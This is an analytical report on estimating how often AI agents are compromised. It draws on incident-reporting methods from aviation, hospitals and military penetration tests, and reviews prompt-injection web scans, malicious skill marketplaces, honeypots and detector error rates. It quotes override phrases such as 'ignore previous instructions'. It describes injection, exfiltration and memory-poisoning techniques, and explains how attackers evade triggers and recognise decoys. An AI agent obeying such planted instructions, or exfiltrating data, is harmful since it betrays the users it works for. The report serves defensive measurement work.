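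Many of the 15,214 encounters were probably legal, because pilots are allowed to keep clear of each other by sight. The 85 closest ones are harder to excuse. Records of the encounters went back years before the crash, and the NTSB criticized the FAA for having access to this data and failing to act on it. After the crash, the NTSB urged the FAA to close part of the helicopter route whenever certain runways were in use.

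A company that runs AI agents could easily be in the same position. It may store millions of traces and search them only after a customer complains, as Anthropic searched its old test runs only after OpenAI's disclosure. Logs of a compromise can't help prevent the next attack until someone searches them.

### Reading charts for harm

Hospitals have staff reporting systems much like those of airlines. To test how much these systems miss, researchers review the charts of a sample of patients, whether or not anyone reported a problem. Medical charts run to hundreds of pages, so reviewers need a way to find the relevant parts. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit, developed the best-known method, the Global Trigger Tool.

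A hospital that uses the tool draws a random sample of charts from patients who have gone home. Two reviewers, usually nurses, separately search each chart for "triggers", which are signs that something may have gone wrong, spending no more than 20 minutes per chart. For example, an order for naloxone is a trigger because the drug reverses opioid overdoses, so the staff may have given the patient too much painkiller. A reviewer who finds a trigger reads the surrounding notes to see what happened, since a trigger doesn't prove harm. The reviewers then compare their findings, and a doctor makes the final decision.

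The tool counts an adverse event if medical care contributed to an unintended physical injury that killed the patient or needed further monitoring, treatment or time in hospital, whether or not anyone made a mistake. This avoids many arguments about blame, but it also makes the count higher than a count of errors that caused injury.

In 2011, Classen and colleagues tested the tool on the records of three US hospitals, alongside the hospitals' voluntary reports and a set of automated indicators. The indicators search for complications in the codes hospitals assign to each stay. The inspector general of the US health department published a study of hospital incident reporting in 2012 and a follow-up in 2025. Both used samples of patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed studies of how many harmful drug reactions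 doctors and others fail to report.

| Study | Sample | Events used for comparison | Share missing from reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classen and colleagues | 795 patient records | 393 adverse events found by the three methods | 99% |
| Inspector general, 2012 | 780 patients discharged in October 2008 | Harm found by reviewing medical records | 86% |
| Inspector general, 2025 | 770 patients discharged in October 2018 | Harm found by reviewing medical records | About half |
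| Hazell and Shakir | 37 studies | Drug reactions found by more thorough methods | 94% (median) |

In the study by Classen and colleagues, the Global Trigger Tool found 354 events, automated indicators found 35 and voluntary reports found four. The hospitals were well regarded for their work on safety, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the missed events. For AI agents, the poor result for the automated indicators is at least as important as the low number of voluntary reports. An easy search of data that an organization collected for other purposes may be barely better than voluntary reporting.

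Chart review also misses events. A reviewer can't find a fall that caused a bruise if the nurse didn't write it down, and the 393 events don't include any that all three methods missed. The 99% is therefore the share of known harm that voluntary reports missed. Those reports must have caught an even smaller share of all harm, unless staff reported many events that the study left out.

For a 2012 study, the inspector general asked hospitals why the reports were missing. Staff hadn't thought about three-fifths of all the events were reportable. About a quarter were of a kind that staff normally reported but hadn't this time. The bigger problem was therefore failure to recognize reportable harm, which called for clearer definitions and better training. A stricter duty to report would have been aimed mainly at the events staff normally reported.

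In the 2025 study, hospitals caught about half of the events. This looks like a big improvement on 14%, although the two studies may have defined "caught" differently. Staff still often failed to recognize events as harm. Hospitals investigated few of the events they caught, and even fewer led to changes that made care safer.

Half of the studies in Hazell and Shakir's review estimated that between 82% and 98% of drug reactions went unreported. To estimate the true number of reactions, one would multiply the number of reports by about 5.6 at the lower end and by 50 at the upper end. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median unreported share was still 85%. If doctors' reporting rates vary this much between drugs, it would be reckless to apply one of these figures to attacks on AI agents.

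### Could companies review agent sessions like charts?

Aviation and medicine use reports to learn why things go wrong and independent reviews of a sample to learn how often. Each method improves the other. ASRS analysts helped the designers of NAOMS decide what to ask, and a hospital can add a trigger after staff report a new kind of harm. In principle, a company could do the same with its agents by drawing sessions at random, having trained people read the complete traces, and dividing the number of compromised sessions by the number read. Reports from users and security staff would help reviewers learn what to look for.

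Attacks on AI agents are probably far rarer than medical harm, so finding them by reviewing a random sample of records would take much more work. Classen and colleagues found adverse events in about a third of hospital admissions, so a few hundred charts contained plenty of them. If attackers compromised one agent session in 10,000 (an invented figure), a random sample of 800 sessions would have only an 8% chance of including a compromised one. A company would have to read about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of finding one, assuming its reviewers never missed an attack. At 20 minutes a session, that would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years for one person.

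Triggers could greatly reduce the reviewers' work. Software might search every session for signs such as an agent sending data to a new address soon after reading an outsider's email, or saving bank account details it found on a web page. Reviewers would then read many of the flagged sessions and a smaller random sample of the rest. They need the random sample to find out what the triggers miss, and the calculation must also allow for reviewers' mistakes.

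Triggers are easier to use in medicine, however. Hospital staff may leave an embarrassing detail out of a chart, but an overdose isn't designed to avoid the triggers, whereas an attack on an agent may be. An attacker who knows that reviewers look for new web addresses can send the data through a service that the agent already uses, as the EchoLeak researchers did with Teams. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a reporting scheme works may design attacks that leave no sign in its reports. A random sample is harder to avoid because the attacker can't know which sessions the reviewers will read, though the attacker can still make each session look innocent.

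Reviewers may also see an attack and not recognize it. A nurse who reviews charts has seen many patients recover normally, and a doctor checks her conclusions. Few people have comparable experience with agents, and a well-written prompt injection may read like an ordinary office notice. In the hospital studies, trained staff often didn't recognize reportable harm even in patients they had treated themselves.

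An investigator can rerun an agent many times with a suspicious email and many times without it, whereas a doctor can't go back and treat the same patient without the drug to see whether the injury still happens. If the agent sends the file in 30 of 100 runs with the email and in none without it, the email is almost certainly the cause. The investigator needs the original context and model, and first has to disconnect the agent from real mailboxes and bank accounts. The test is better for confirming attacks than for finding them, because somebody must already suspect the email.

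The lack of a common recorder is perhaps the easiest problem to fix. Regulators specify what an airliner's recorder must store, so a steep descent means much the same thing across airlines' data. AI agents have no equivalent. Pustozerova and colleagues found no standard for security reports on agents, and one company may keep full contexts while another keeps only a list of tool calls. If the first company finds twice as many attacks per session, it may have less secure agents or just better records. A shared minimum record would make comparisons between companies fairer.

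Records also have to last long enough to be reviewed. In 2022, the inspector general published the first results from patients discharged in October 2018, more than three years earlier. Even a much faster study would take longer than six months, so if agent logs expire after that time, the researchers would have to draw the sample early and preserve those sessions in full. Preserving a few thousand sessions also raises far fewer privacy concerns than keeping millions.

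It also matters who reads the sample. Companies that sell agents have a commercial reason to find few attacks, and security vendors have one to find many. Hospitals didn't choose which charts the inspector general examined. A comparable study of agents would need an outside body that can select sessions from many companies, read them in confidence, and publish the rate without naming the companies. NASA is a good model for confidentiality, but its handling of NAOMS is a reason to agree on the terms of publication before anyone knows the results.

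## What do web scans and decoy systems measure?

Researchers can search public web pages for instructions aimed at AI agents, or set up decoy systems that attract attackers and record what they do, without anyone's permission. To review agent sessions, outsiders need companies to open their records. Scans and decoys both detect attempted attacks even if no victim notices or reports them. Neither method shows by itself how many real agents attackers have compromised, because a scan finds malicious pages but not the agents that read them, and a decoy records attacks on a system that nobody uses.

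### Searching 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases typical of attacks, such as "ignore previous instructions". The addresses were about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They took the phrases from earlier research and reports of attacks, then swapped in synonyms to expand the list to 3,963. They also looked for such phrases in Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet.

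The three sources produced 31,206 matches. Many were tutorials, code examples or news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches, handling similar ones as a group. They confirmed 15,387 as instructions meant for an AI system. The team accepted every match in an HTTP header (technical information that a server sends ahead of a page) without further review because it judged that such phrases rarely appear there by accident.

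Only the Common Crawl results can be used to estimate what share of pages contain injections, because the team retrieved pages from Censys and Shodan only if they matched a phrase. In Common Crawl, the reviewers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million.

The figure of 8 per million is a minimum for injections on the public web, because the search misses unfamiliar wordings, most other languages and instructions inside images. The EchoLeak email, which was written as if to a human reader, would probably have matched none of the phrases. A site can also show its instructions only to AI agents and send Common Crawl an ordinary page. The archive also has little from behind login screens. The rate of attacks could still be lower than 8 per million, because many of the injections aren't attacks in any ordinary sense.

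The 9,676 pages belong to only 285 hosts (a host is roughly a website), or about 34 pages each. One wording, which tells the AI to write a story, appears on 1,463 pages across two hosts. A site owner can add an instruction to thousands of pages with a single change, so in these cases the number of hosts is closer to the number of people who decided to add one. For a site that carries job advertisements from many employers, the number of pages is a better estimate.

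Site operators placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections themselves. Another 17.6% were in material that others publish through a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. An operator can be a criminal with a scam site, so the purpose of the instructions matters too. Across all three sources, the largest group, 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by telling them to return nonsense. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal data or copyright, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word. Only 13 were meant to steal information. Most of the injections therefore look like the work of site owners who dislike automated visitors or are playing a joke on them, not criminal attacks on agents.

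Many of the instructions are also old. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, and 66% of the copies from a year before already contained an injection. A scan counts the injections on the web at one time, whereas an incident count covers events over a period. Two scans a year apart could find largely the same pages, and adding their results would count those pages twice.

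### Why pages times compliance is not compromises

To test whether the injections work, Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models 100 pages, each containing a different injected prompt, and asked for a summary of each page. Each model received every page in four formats, for 5,200 trials in total. Every answer was then read by hand to see whether the model had followed the injected prompt.

| Format of the page | Model followed the injection | Model failed to give a usable answer |
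|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models did worst, with 8% compliance on plain text. Compliance was probably higher on plain text than in the other formats because it removes clues that somebody has hidden the text, such as a font size of zero. However, the low rates for HTML and raw responses are partly due to pages that were too long for some models, so they overstate the models' resistance. Plain text also leaves out headers and comments, so some prompts may never have reached the model in that format. If so, compliance with the prompts that did was higher than 3.9%.

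It is tempting to multiply 9,676 pages by 3.9% and conclude that about 377 of them compromise agents. The sample doesn't support even that, because the team drew it from distinct prompts, so a wording on a thousand pages had no more weight than one on a single page. More importantly, a page compromises nobody until an agent reads it. The number of compromises a page causes is roughly:

compromises = visits by agents × share of visits in which the model receives the instruction × compliance rate for that agent and task

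The scan has no data on visits, so it cannot measure how many compromises a malicious page causes. To use invented figures, a page with 8% compliance causes none if no agent visits it, while a page with 1% compliance causes 10,000 if a million visits each deliver the instruction. Whether a visit delivers the instruction depends on the agent's software. More than half of the injections that site operators placed were in headers, which many agents may never pass to the model.

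The trials estimate how often a model follows instructions in a page when it is asked to summarize the page and can do nothing else. An agent with a payment card might be less likely to follow an instruction to spend money, or it might be more likely to if the instruction seems to fit a longer task. The damage also depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that obeys an instruction to return random numbers has been compromised, but its owner may lose only the summary.

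A company that runs a browser agent could fill in most of the missing numbers. It could take a scan's list of pages containing injections, find every session in which its agents loaded one of them, and read the traces of those sessions to see what the agents did next. The result would cover only known injections and one company's agents, but it would give both the number of compromises and the number of sessions exposed.

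### Three other reports from 2026

Google also searched Common Crawl's monthly releases, which contain two to three billion pages each. It looked for common phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each suspicious passage, and then had people check the results. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses telemetry from the company's products. Another security company, Forcepoint, searched public websites for live examples, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

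| Study | Source | What it includes | Period | Published numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of one Common Crawl release, plus Censys and Shodan | Explicit instructions to AI systems, whatever their purpose | October 2025 for Common Crawl | 15,387 injections; 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl |
| Google | Several Common Crawl releases | Pranks, guidance, promotion and deterrence, with malicious cases separate | November 2025 to February 2026 | 32% growth in malicious cases, without counts |
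| Unit 42 | Company telemetry | Injections graded by the attacker's intent | Published March 2026, with no start or end date | 12 described cases, and percentages without a total |
| Forcepoint | Threat hunting on public websites | Live payloads found through phrases such as "If you are an LLM" | Published in the same week as Google's findings | Individual cases |

The 32% growth Google reported in its malicious category is hard to judge without the underlying counts. A rise from 2,500 malicious pages to 3,300 would be strong evidence of growth, but a rise from 25 to 33 could easily be chance. The archive's size also varies from month to month, and a release of three billion pages should contain more malicious ones than a release of two billion, even if the share of malicious pages is the same. The figure covers only injections Google classed as malicious, so it doesn't show that all injections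 increased by a third.

The reports also give different impressions of how serious the attacks are. Google found little sophisticated activity and thought most of the malicious pages were experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Unit 42 concludes that attackers are actively using the technique and classifies 14.2% of the intents it found as data destruction, but without its total, that share could represent a handful of pages or hundreds. In the much larger collection by Khodayari and colleagues, about 1% of injections (157) contained commands to destroy data. A security company's products probably encounter more malicious sites than a general archive does, and the company has a commercial reason to emphasize them.

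Unit 42's best example is a scam page selling "military glasses". It contained 24 attempts to make an AI system that checks advertisements approve it, including white text on a white background and commands in several languages. This is clearly an attack, and the site's own operator placed it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has fooled a working ad checker, so the page is evidence only of an attempt.

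The reports' findings can't simply be added together, because some may overlap. Google used the same archive as Khodayari and colleagues. Forcepoint and Unit 42 both describe a page that tells agents to send money through PayPal and another that hides a Stripe donation link in its metadata, and these may well be the same pages.

### Malicious skills in marketplaces

An agent skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that a user installs so an agent can do a new task. Some marketplaces let anyone publish a skill, so an attacker can offer one that looks useful but steals data. Researchers can download a whole marketplace and calculate the share of its skills that they identify as malicious.

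Of 98,380 skills, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed by their behaviour that 157 were malicious, or about one in 630. One group was behind 54.1% of the malicious activity, so there were far fewer attackers than malicious skills. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) covers 134,934 skills from three marketplaces and reports 82 that hid a malicious purpose behind a legitimate-looking one. People reviewed only a sample of the skills its detector had flagged, so the rate of about one in 1,650 is a minimum. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 confirmed cases, mostly or entirely from the marketplace ClawHub. It counts renamed copies separately, and its team ran out of time to check everything it had flagged.

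Automated flags alone would give very different results. *Context Matters* (2026) found that scanners rarely agree and that most flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. A marketplace can therefore look dangerous mainly because of the choice of scanner.

Much higher percentages usually describe weaknesses rather than attacks. *SkillProbe* (2026) reports that an earlier audit of 31,132 skills found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. A vulnerable skill exposes its user to attack, but its author may be honest and attackers may never exploit it. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) measures exposure by the authority a skill grants. At its two highest levels of exposure, benign skills outnumbered suspicious ones by four to one, and only the suspicious ones are evidence of an attempted attack.

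A confirmed malicious skill can cause a compromise only after someone installs it and an agent runs it. The marketplaces removed all 157 skills in the first study after the researchers reported them. Removal protects future users but doesn't show how many people had already installed the skills. Download figures would help, but attackers can inflate them to make a skill look popular.

### How a decoy records an attack

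A decoy on the internet imitates a model or tool server, responds to connections as the real software would, and saves each request. In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) describe a decoy that imitates 14 services, including a server for MCP, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. InferD contains no language model and picks each answer from a prepared set. It logs commands without running them, and a firewall rule stops it from contacting other machines, so an attacker can't use it to attack anyone else.

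InferD also offers fake passwords and access keys. If someone uses one, the researchers know that an attacker found it. Nobody used one during InferD's first eight weeks.

InferD recorded an attack aimed at LiteLLM, software that connects applications to models and tools. LiteLLM can test a connection to a tool server, and the person who requests the test can specify a program to start. Attackers sent a program that would search the machine for passwords and cloud access keys and return them inside the description of a tool. A company watching for unusual outgoing connections would not have seen the theft, because the data would have left in the reply to the attacker's request. InferD saved the program, so the researchers could study it safely.

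A decoy agent could record indirect injections as well. Researchers could give it a mailbox and a folder of fake documents, let it process whatever strangers sent, and keep the full trace. If it then sent a fake document to an outsider, they would have a record of both the malicious email and the compromise. But this depends on attackers emailing the agent, and they have little reason to email one whose owner they have never heard of.

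The published deployments mostly imitate servers and wait for connections. Many use Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machine.

| Deployment | Period | Recorded | Internet addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise, Ollama decoys | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions | 2 addresses behind 80,469 of the sessions |
| Zenity Labs, decoys for Ollama, LiteLLM, LangServe and the agent software OpenClaw | 22 February to 3 June 2026 | About 60,000 checks that a server was working and 31,000 requests for its list of models | More than 1,400 |
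| Hammouchi and Lenzini, InferD | Eight weeks, May to July 2026 | 24,192 requests, 601 of them with attack programs | 2,342, of which 3 sent the attack programs |
| Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, four Ollama decoys | 29 June to 20 September 2026 (84 days) | 290,887 requests | 2,793 |

Elzer and colleagues also cite HIVE-AI, which imitated five services and received 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days.

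Most of this traffic is reconnaissance. About 79% of the requests to the decoys run by Elzer and colleagues were for the server's list of models or its software version. Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security for AI agents, believes the scanning is part of a broader malicious campaign, but acknowledges that none of it is a complete attack. Some of the visitors aren't attackers. GreyNoise thinks one of the two main campaigns it recorded was probably the work of security researchers or people looking for bug bounties, although it calls all 91,403 sessions attacks.

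Elzer and colleagues also recorded more serious attempts, such as trying to read password files and run software that mines cryptocurrency. In 27 requests, someone tried to change a model's instructions so that it would ask for a Bitcoin donation. A few visitors tried to use the server as an agent by asking it to read and write files.

The totals depend heavily on a few busy machines. In GreyNoise's data, two addresses produced 88% of the sessions, all within eleven days. InferD's 601 requests with attack programs came from three addresses and contained two versions of the same program, so they may have come from a single attacker.

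Request counts also depend on which decoy is used. Elzer and colleagues ran a simple decoy and a more realistic one in both a commercial cloud and a university network. Over the same 84 days, the simple decoy in the cloud received 156,169 requests and the realistic one at the university received 20,465. Multiplying each decoy's daily average by the nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers that the team found listed on Shodan would give about 37 million requests a day based on the first decoy and 5 million based on the second. Most of those requests would be for a list of models, and neither estimate would show how many servers anyone had broken into.

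### Decoys for AI attackers

Some decoys that researchers call "LLM honeypots" are meant to detect attackers that are themselves AI agents. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), two research groups introduced the idea independently in late 2024. The decoy contains a hidden instruction that a human intruder would ignore but an AI agent may follow, so that the agent reveals itself or spoils its own attack. These decoys can show how often hackers use agents, but their results don't belong in a count of attacks on agents.

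### What decoys miss

Decoys on the open internet mostly attract opportunistic attackers, who will take any machine they can find. An attacker who wants one company's customer records has no reason to try an unknown server. He will write to that company's agent, perhaps in a message that mentions a real project. Nobody knows what share of attacks on agents is opportunistic.

Many attacks also arrive through channels a public decoy can't observe, such as email, shared documents and internal chat. Hammouchi and Lenzini say their decoy can't observe software that an attacker has altered before the victim installs it. The decoy also can't observe instructions that pass from one session to a later one, as in memory poisoning.

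Attackers can recognize decoys. The decoy InferD gives prepared answers that soon repeat, and it can't answer questions that require reasoning. Attackers ask simple test questions. GreyNoise's decoys received one about the number of US states 27,778 times, and decoys run by Elzer and colleagues received more than 31,000 arithmetic problems. The more realistic decoys in that study could do basic sums, while the simple ones gave a fixed reply. Some visits that look like harmless reconnaissance may therefore come from attackers who would have gone further if the decoy had answered correctly.

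AI may make it easier for attackers to recognize decoys. *Say Shibboleth* cites a test in which an attacking agent correctly identified open-source decoys in 97% of cases when its instructions included clues to look for, compared with 19% without them. Attackers who leave after recognizing a decoy are probably more careful than average, so the decoy's log makes attackers as a whole look less skilled than they are.

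A company can detect some of these attackers by placing decoys inside its real systems. For example, it might leave an email containing a fake password in the mailbox its agent reads, and set an alert for any attempt to use the password. If an attacker tricks the agent into sending out that email and then tries the password, the company learns of a compromise through a private channel, which a decoy on the open internet can't detect. The company gets no alert if the attacker takes a different email or never tries the password.

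## How many attacks does a detector miss?

A company can learn how many attacks it misses by launching harmless attacks on its own systems without warning the people who are supposed to notice them. Because it knows how many attacks it planted, it can calculate what share its software and staff detect and what share they report. The US Department of Defense did this with ordinary computers in the 1990s, and its results show both what planted attacks can measure and how easily those measurements can be misused.

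### 38,000 attacks on the Pentagon's own computers

Starting in 1992, the US Defense Department's Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) tried to break into military computers over the internet, at the request of the bases that used them. *Information Security* (1996), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives the results.

| Stage | Attacks | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
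| Launched by DISA | 38,000 | – |
| Successful | about 24,700 | 65% |
| Detected by the target | 988 | 4% |
| Reported to DISA | 267 | 27% |

The table shows failures of detection and reporting separately, whereas a count of reports would combine them. The bases failed to detect 96% of the successful attacks and failed to report 73% of those they did detect. The low reporting rate isn't surprising, since the department had no policy that required internal reports. In an Air Force survey, 325 of 709 system administrators didn't know the procedures for reporting incidents and weaknesses. But even if the bases had reported every attack they detected, the number of reports would have risen only from 267 to 988.

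To estimate the number of real attacks from real reports, we need to know how many attacks each report represents. In DISA's tests, there was one report for every 142 attempts, or one for every 93 successful attacks. GAO writes that only about "1 in 150 successful attacks" drew an active response, which doesn't follow from its own figures. It seems to have divided all attempts by the number of reports, then called the result a share of successful attacks. The document's opening summary gives a different ratio, 1 in 500, without explaining it.

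Military sites officially reported 559 attacks in 1995. At the tests' rate of 142 attacks per report, that implies about 79,000 attempts, of which about 52,000 would have succeeded. The published estimate is that the department may have suffered as many as 250,000 attacks that year, or about 447 per report. That ratio is fairly close to the summary's 1 in 500 but about three times the tests' rate. GAO attributes the estimate to DISA's data but doesn't show the calculation.

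The figure of 79,000 is doubtful because it assumes that bases detected and reported real attacks at the same rate as DISA's test attacks. DISA used well-known weaknesses and widely available techniques, so a skilled spy's attacks might have been harder to detect. The tests covered less than 1% of the department's systems, and bases that asked for a test may have been more careful than the rest. The true number of attacks per report could therefore be higher than 142. It could also be lower, if some staff guessed that an attack was a test and didn't report it.

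A multiplier also goes out of date. Official reports more than doubled each year, from 53 in 1992 to 559 in 1995, and GAO writes that attacks were doubling too. But with a fixed multiplier, any improvement in detection or reporting also produces an apparent rise in attacks. GAO later recorded that the military began to require incident reports in August 1997. If bases had then reported everything they detected, each report would have represented 25 successful attacks instead of 93, and multiplying by 93 would have overestimated the total almost fourfold.

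### Correcting for false alarms

DISA's tests measured missed attacks but not false alarms. Software that screens an agent's sessions makes both kinds of error, so the number of sessions it flags isn't enough to work out the true number of attacks. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, describe a similar problem in factories. If a single inspector misses some defects, the inspector's counts alone aren't enough to work out both the number of defects and the share missed. A company therefore has to measure its detector's accuracy separately, using planted attacks for the detection rate (sensitivity) and sessions known to be harmless for the false alarm rate.

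With those two rates, a company can correct the count using a formula that medical statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it from the two ways in which a session can be flagged. Either it contains an attack and the detector finds it, or it's harmless and the detector raises a false alarm:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

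Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives:

flagged share = true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 1,200 of a million sessions and finds 60% of attacks. The table gives the estimated number of attacked sessions for three values of specificity.

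| Specificity | False alarms | Real attacks among the flags | Estimated attacks in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | about 500 | about 700 | 1,168 |
| 99.9% | about 1,000 | about 200 | 334 |
| 99.88% | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |

A difference of 0.07 percentage points in the specificity therefore changes the estimated number of attacks on the company from zero to more than a thousand. The detection rate matters much less. At a specificity of 99.9%, halving the detection rate to 30% only doubles the estimate, from 334 to 669.

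At a specificity of 99.8%, the formula gives a negative number of attacks, because the expected number of false alarms is larger than the total number of flags. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* replaces negative results with zero, but a clearly negative result is a sign that the specificity is probably wrong for these sessions. If the detector flags harmless sessions as often as attacked ones, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer.

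Few companies could measure specificity precisely enough to estimate the number of attacks. If a detector raises 10 false alarms in 10,000 harmless sessions, its specificity appears to be 99.9%. But the true false alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 5 to 18 in 10,000, so the estimated number of attacks could range from zero to about 1,200.

Medical researchers had the same difficulty early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In a survey in Santa Clara County, California, 50 of 3,330 people tested positive for antibodies. The test had also given false positives for 2 of 401 people known not to have antibodies. The formula puts the share of people with antibodies at about 1.1%, but 2 in 401 is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 1.8%, which would be enough to produce all 50 positives. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) concludes that a share of zero is statistically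 plausible, although common sense rules it out because the county had known cases. A company can't rule out zero attacks by common sense, because its agents could quite possibly go a month without one.

The company can avoid much of this problem by having people check the flags. At 20 minutes each, 1,200 flags would take 400 hours. If the reviewers confirm 200 real attacks, the company can divide that number by the 60% detection rate to estimate about 333 attacks in total, without knowing the specificity. The estimate still depends on the reviewers recognizing real attacks.

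### How often do detectors raise false alarms?

Injection detectors vary widely in how often they flag harmless material. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on the output of an agent's tools, such as calendar entries and payment records. To get harmless output, Liu ran the tools on simulated tasks that contained no attacks. Some detectors flagged none of this output, while one flagged more than 90% of it in one of the two simulations. Another detector, PIGuard, gave the message "Password updated" the highest possible attack score.

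Even a detector that raises no false alarms in such a test could raise enough in use to explain all its flags. The smaller version of Meta's detector Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,872 harmless outputs, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.16%. In the example above, a rate of 0.12% was enough to explain every flag.

Researchers often compare detectors at a false alarm rate of 1%, which is much too high for counting rare attacks. In a million sessions, that rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms. If 334 of the sessions contained attacks and the detector found 60% of them, only about 2% of the sessions it flagged would contain attacks. The false alarm rate per session can be even higher if the detector checks each tool output separately. A session with 20 outputs, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors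 are independent.

A false alarm rate measured in one place may also be wrong in another. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a detector on material similar to its training data. It scored above 0.98 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. But it also flagged about a third of the harmless prompts on security-related subjects that they collected from public sources. They chose these prompts to be difficult, so this result doesn't predict the false alarm rate in ordinary use. Still, a rate measured in a company's sales department may not hold for its security team, whose ordinary email is full of phrases that look like attacks.

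Sometimes developers test a detector on the wrong kind of harmless session. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) re-examines a detector for memory poisoning. The original false alarm rate came from sessions in which an attacker had poisoned the memory but the agent had not leaked anything. In ordinary sessions, the detector flagged any agent that looked something up in its memory and then sent an email. It would therefore flag an assistant that recalls a deadline and emails its team, which would make it almost useless for counting attacks on such an assistant.

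### What does finding nothing prove?

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no attack. The other sessions may still include some, but the company can calculate an upper bound on how common attacks are. If the share of attacked sessions is p, the chance that the sample contains none is (1 − p)^10,000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. If p were higher, the sample would have had a more than 95% chance of including an attacked session, so 3 in 10,000 is the 95% upper bound. When a large sample contains no attacks, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the sample size.

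This calculation assumes that the reviewers never miss an attack. If they find only 60%, the bound rises to 5 in 10,000 (3 in 10,000 divided by 0.6). A company with a million sessions a year could then have had up to 500 attacked sessions, even though its reviewers found none. The 500 is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero.

The 60% is also only an estimate. If it came from reviewers who found 60 of 100 planted attacks, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%, which puts the bound between 4 and 6 in 10,000. The error could be much larger if the reviewers are good at finding one type of attack and poor at another. For example, if they find only 5% of poisoned memory entries, they could find none in the sample even if there were 6,000 such cases per million sessions.

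The sample also has to represent the sessions the company wants to know about. Ten thousand sessions from one quiet week don't represent a whole year. Reviewers also can't find an injection if the log no longer contains its text. Reading more sessions lowers the bound only slowly. Lowering it from 500 attacks per million sessions to 50 would require the same reviewers to read 100,000 sessions and find no attacks, which would take more than 33,000 hours at 20 minutes per session.

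Companies' statements about attacks would be more informative if they included the inputs to this arithmetic. After EchoLeak, Microsoft said that its customers were unaffected. If it had also published how many records it searched, how it chose them and what share of planted leaks the search found, outsiders could have calculated how many real leaks it might have missed.

### Planting attacks on working agents

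A company could test its agents much as DISA tested military computers, but with a better design. Suppose it wants to know how well its staff and software protect the AI office assistants that 5,000 employees use. It would choose mailboxes and dates at random, because testers who pick their own targets may favour departments that are easy to reach or known to be careless. It would also spread the attacks over several months, since staff who have just discovered one will look harder for the next.

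The study should include several types of attack, such as malicious emails, web pages, tool descriptions and false memory entries, and some should take effect only weeks later. The company should report a separate detection rate for each type. If it detects 90% of malicious emails and 10% of false memory entries, a test with equal numbers of each gives an average of 50%. But if four-fifths of real attacks are false memory entries and the rest are malicious emails, the company detects only 26% of them.

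The people who respond to attacks must not know when the tests will happen. A small group outside the security team would keep a list of the planted attacks and could stop the study if something went wrong. Staff who suspect a test should still have to report it as a real attack. Otherwise, an attacker could avoid being reported just by putting "security test" in the subject line.

It is difficult to make the attacks both safe and realistic. The planted instruction could tell the agent to send a fake document, marked with a unique code, to an outside address that the company controls. Asking the agent to write a poem would be even safer, but Liu found that almost every detector missed most injections that asked for an unrelated, harmless task. A study that planted only such requests could therefore underestimate how many thefts the detector would find. The testers also have to remove any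 false memory entries afterwards, so that the entries don't cause a real mistake months later.

The company then has to count each stage separately. The results in this table are invented.

| Stage | Planted attacks |
|---|---|
| Launched | 1,000 |
| Read by an agent | 800 |
| Agent compromised | 100 |
| Compromise detected | 40 |
| Compromise reported to the security team | 12 |

There is one report for about every 8 compromises, or every 83 attempts. If the security team receives 50 reports of real compromises in a year, the company should multiply by 8.3 and estimate about 417 compromises. Multiplying by 83 would give the number of attempts, and only if real attackers succeeded as often as the testers did. GAO seems to have confused these two ratios. The company would also need to count reports of failed attacks separately so they aren't treated as compromises.

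The estimate of 417 is still rough. With 12 reports for 100 compromises, the true share of compromises that staff report could be about 6% to 20%, so 50 real reports could represent 250 to 790 compromises. If the study had produced 120 reports for 1,000 compromises, the range would narrow to about 350 to 500. A company whose agents resist most attacks may need many thousands of attempts to produce 1,000 compromises.

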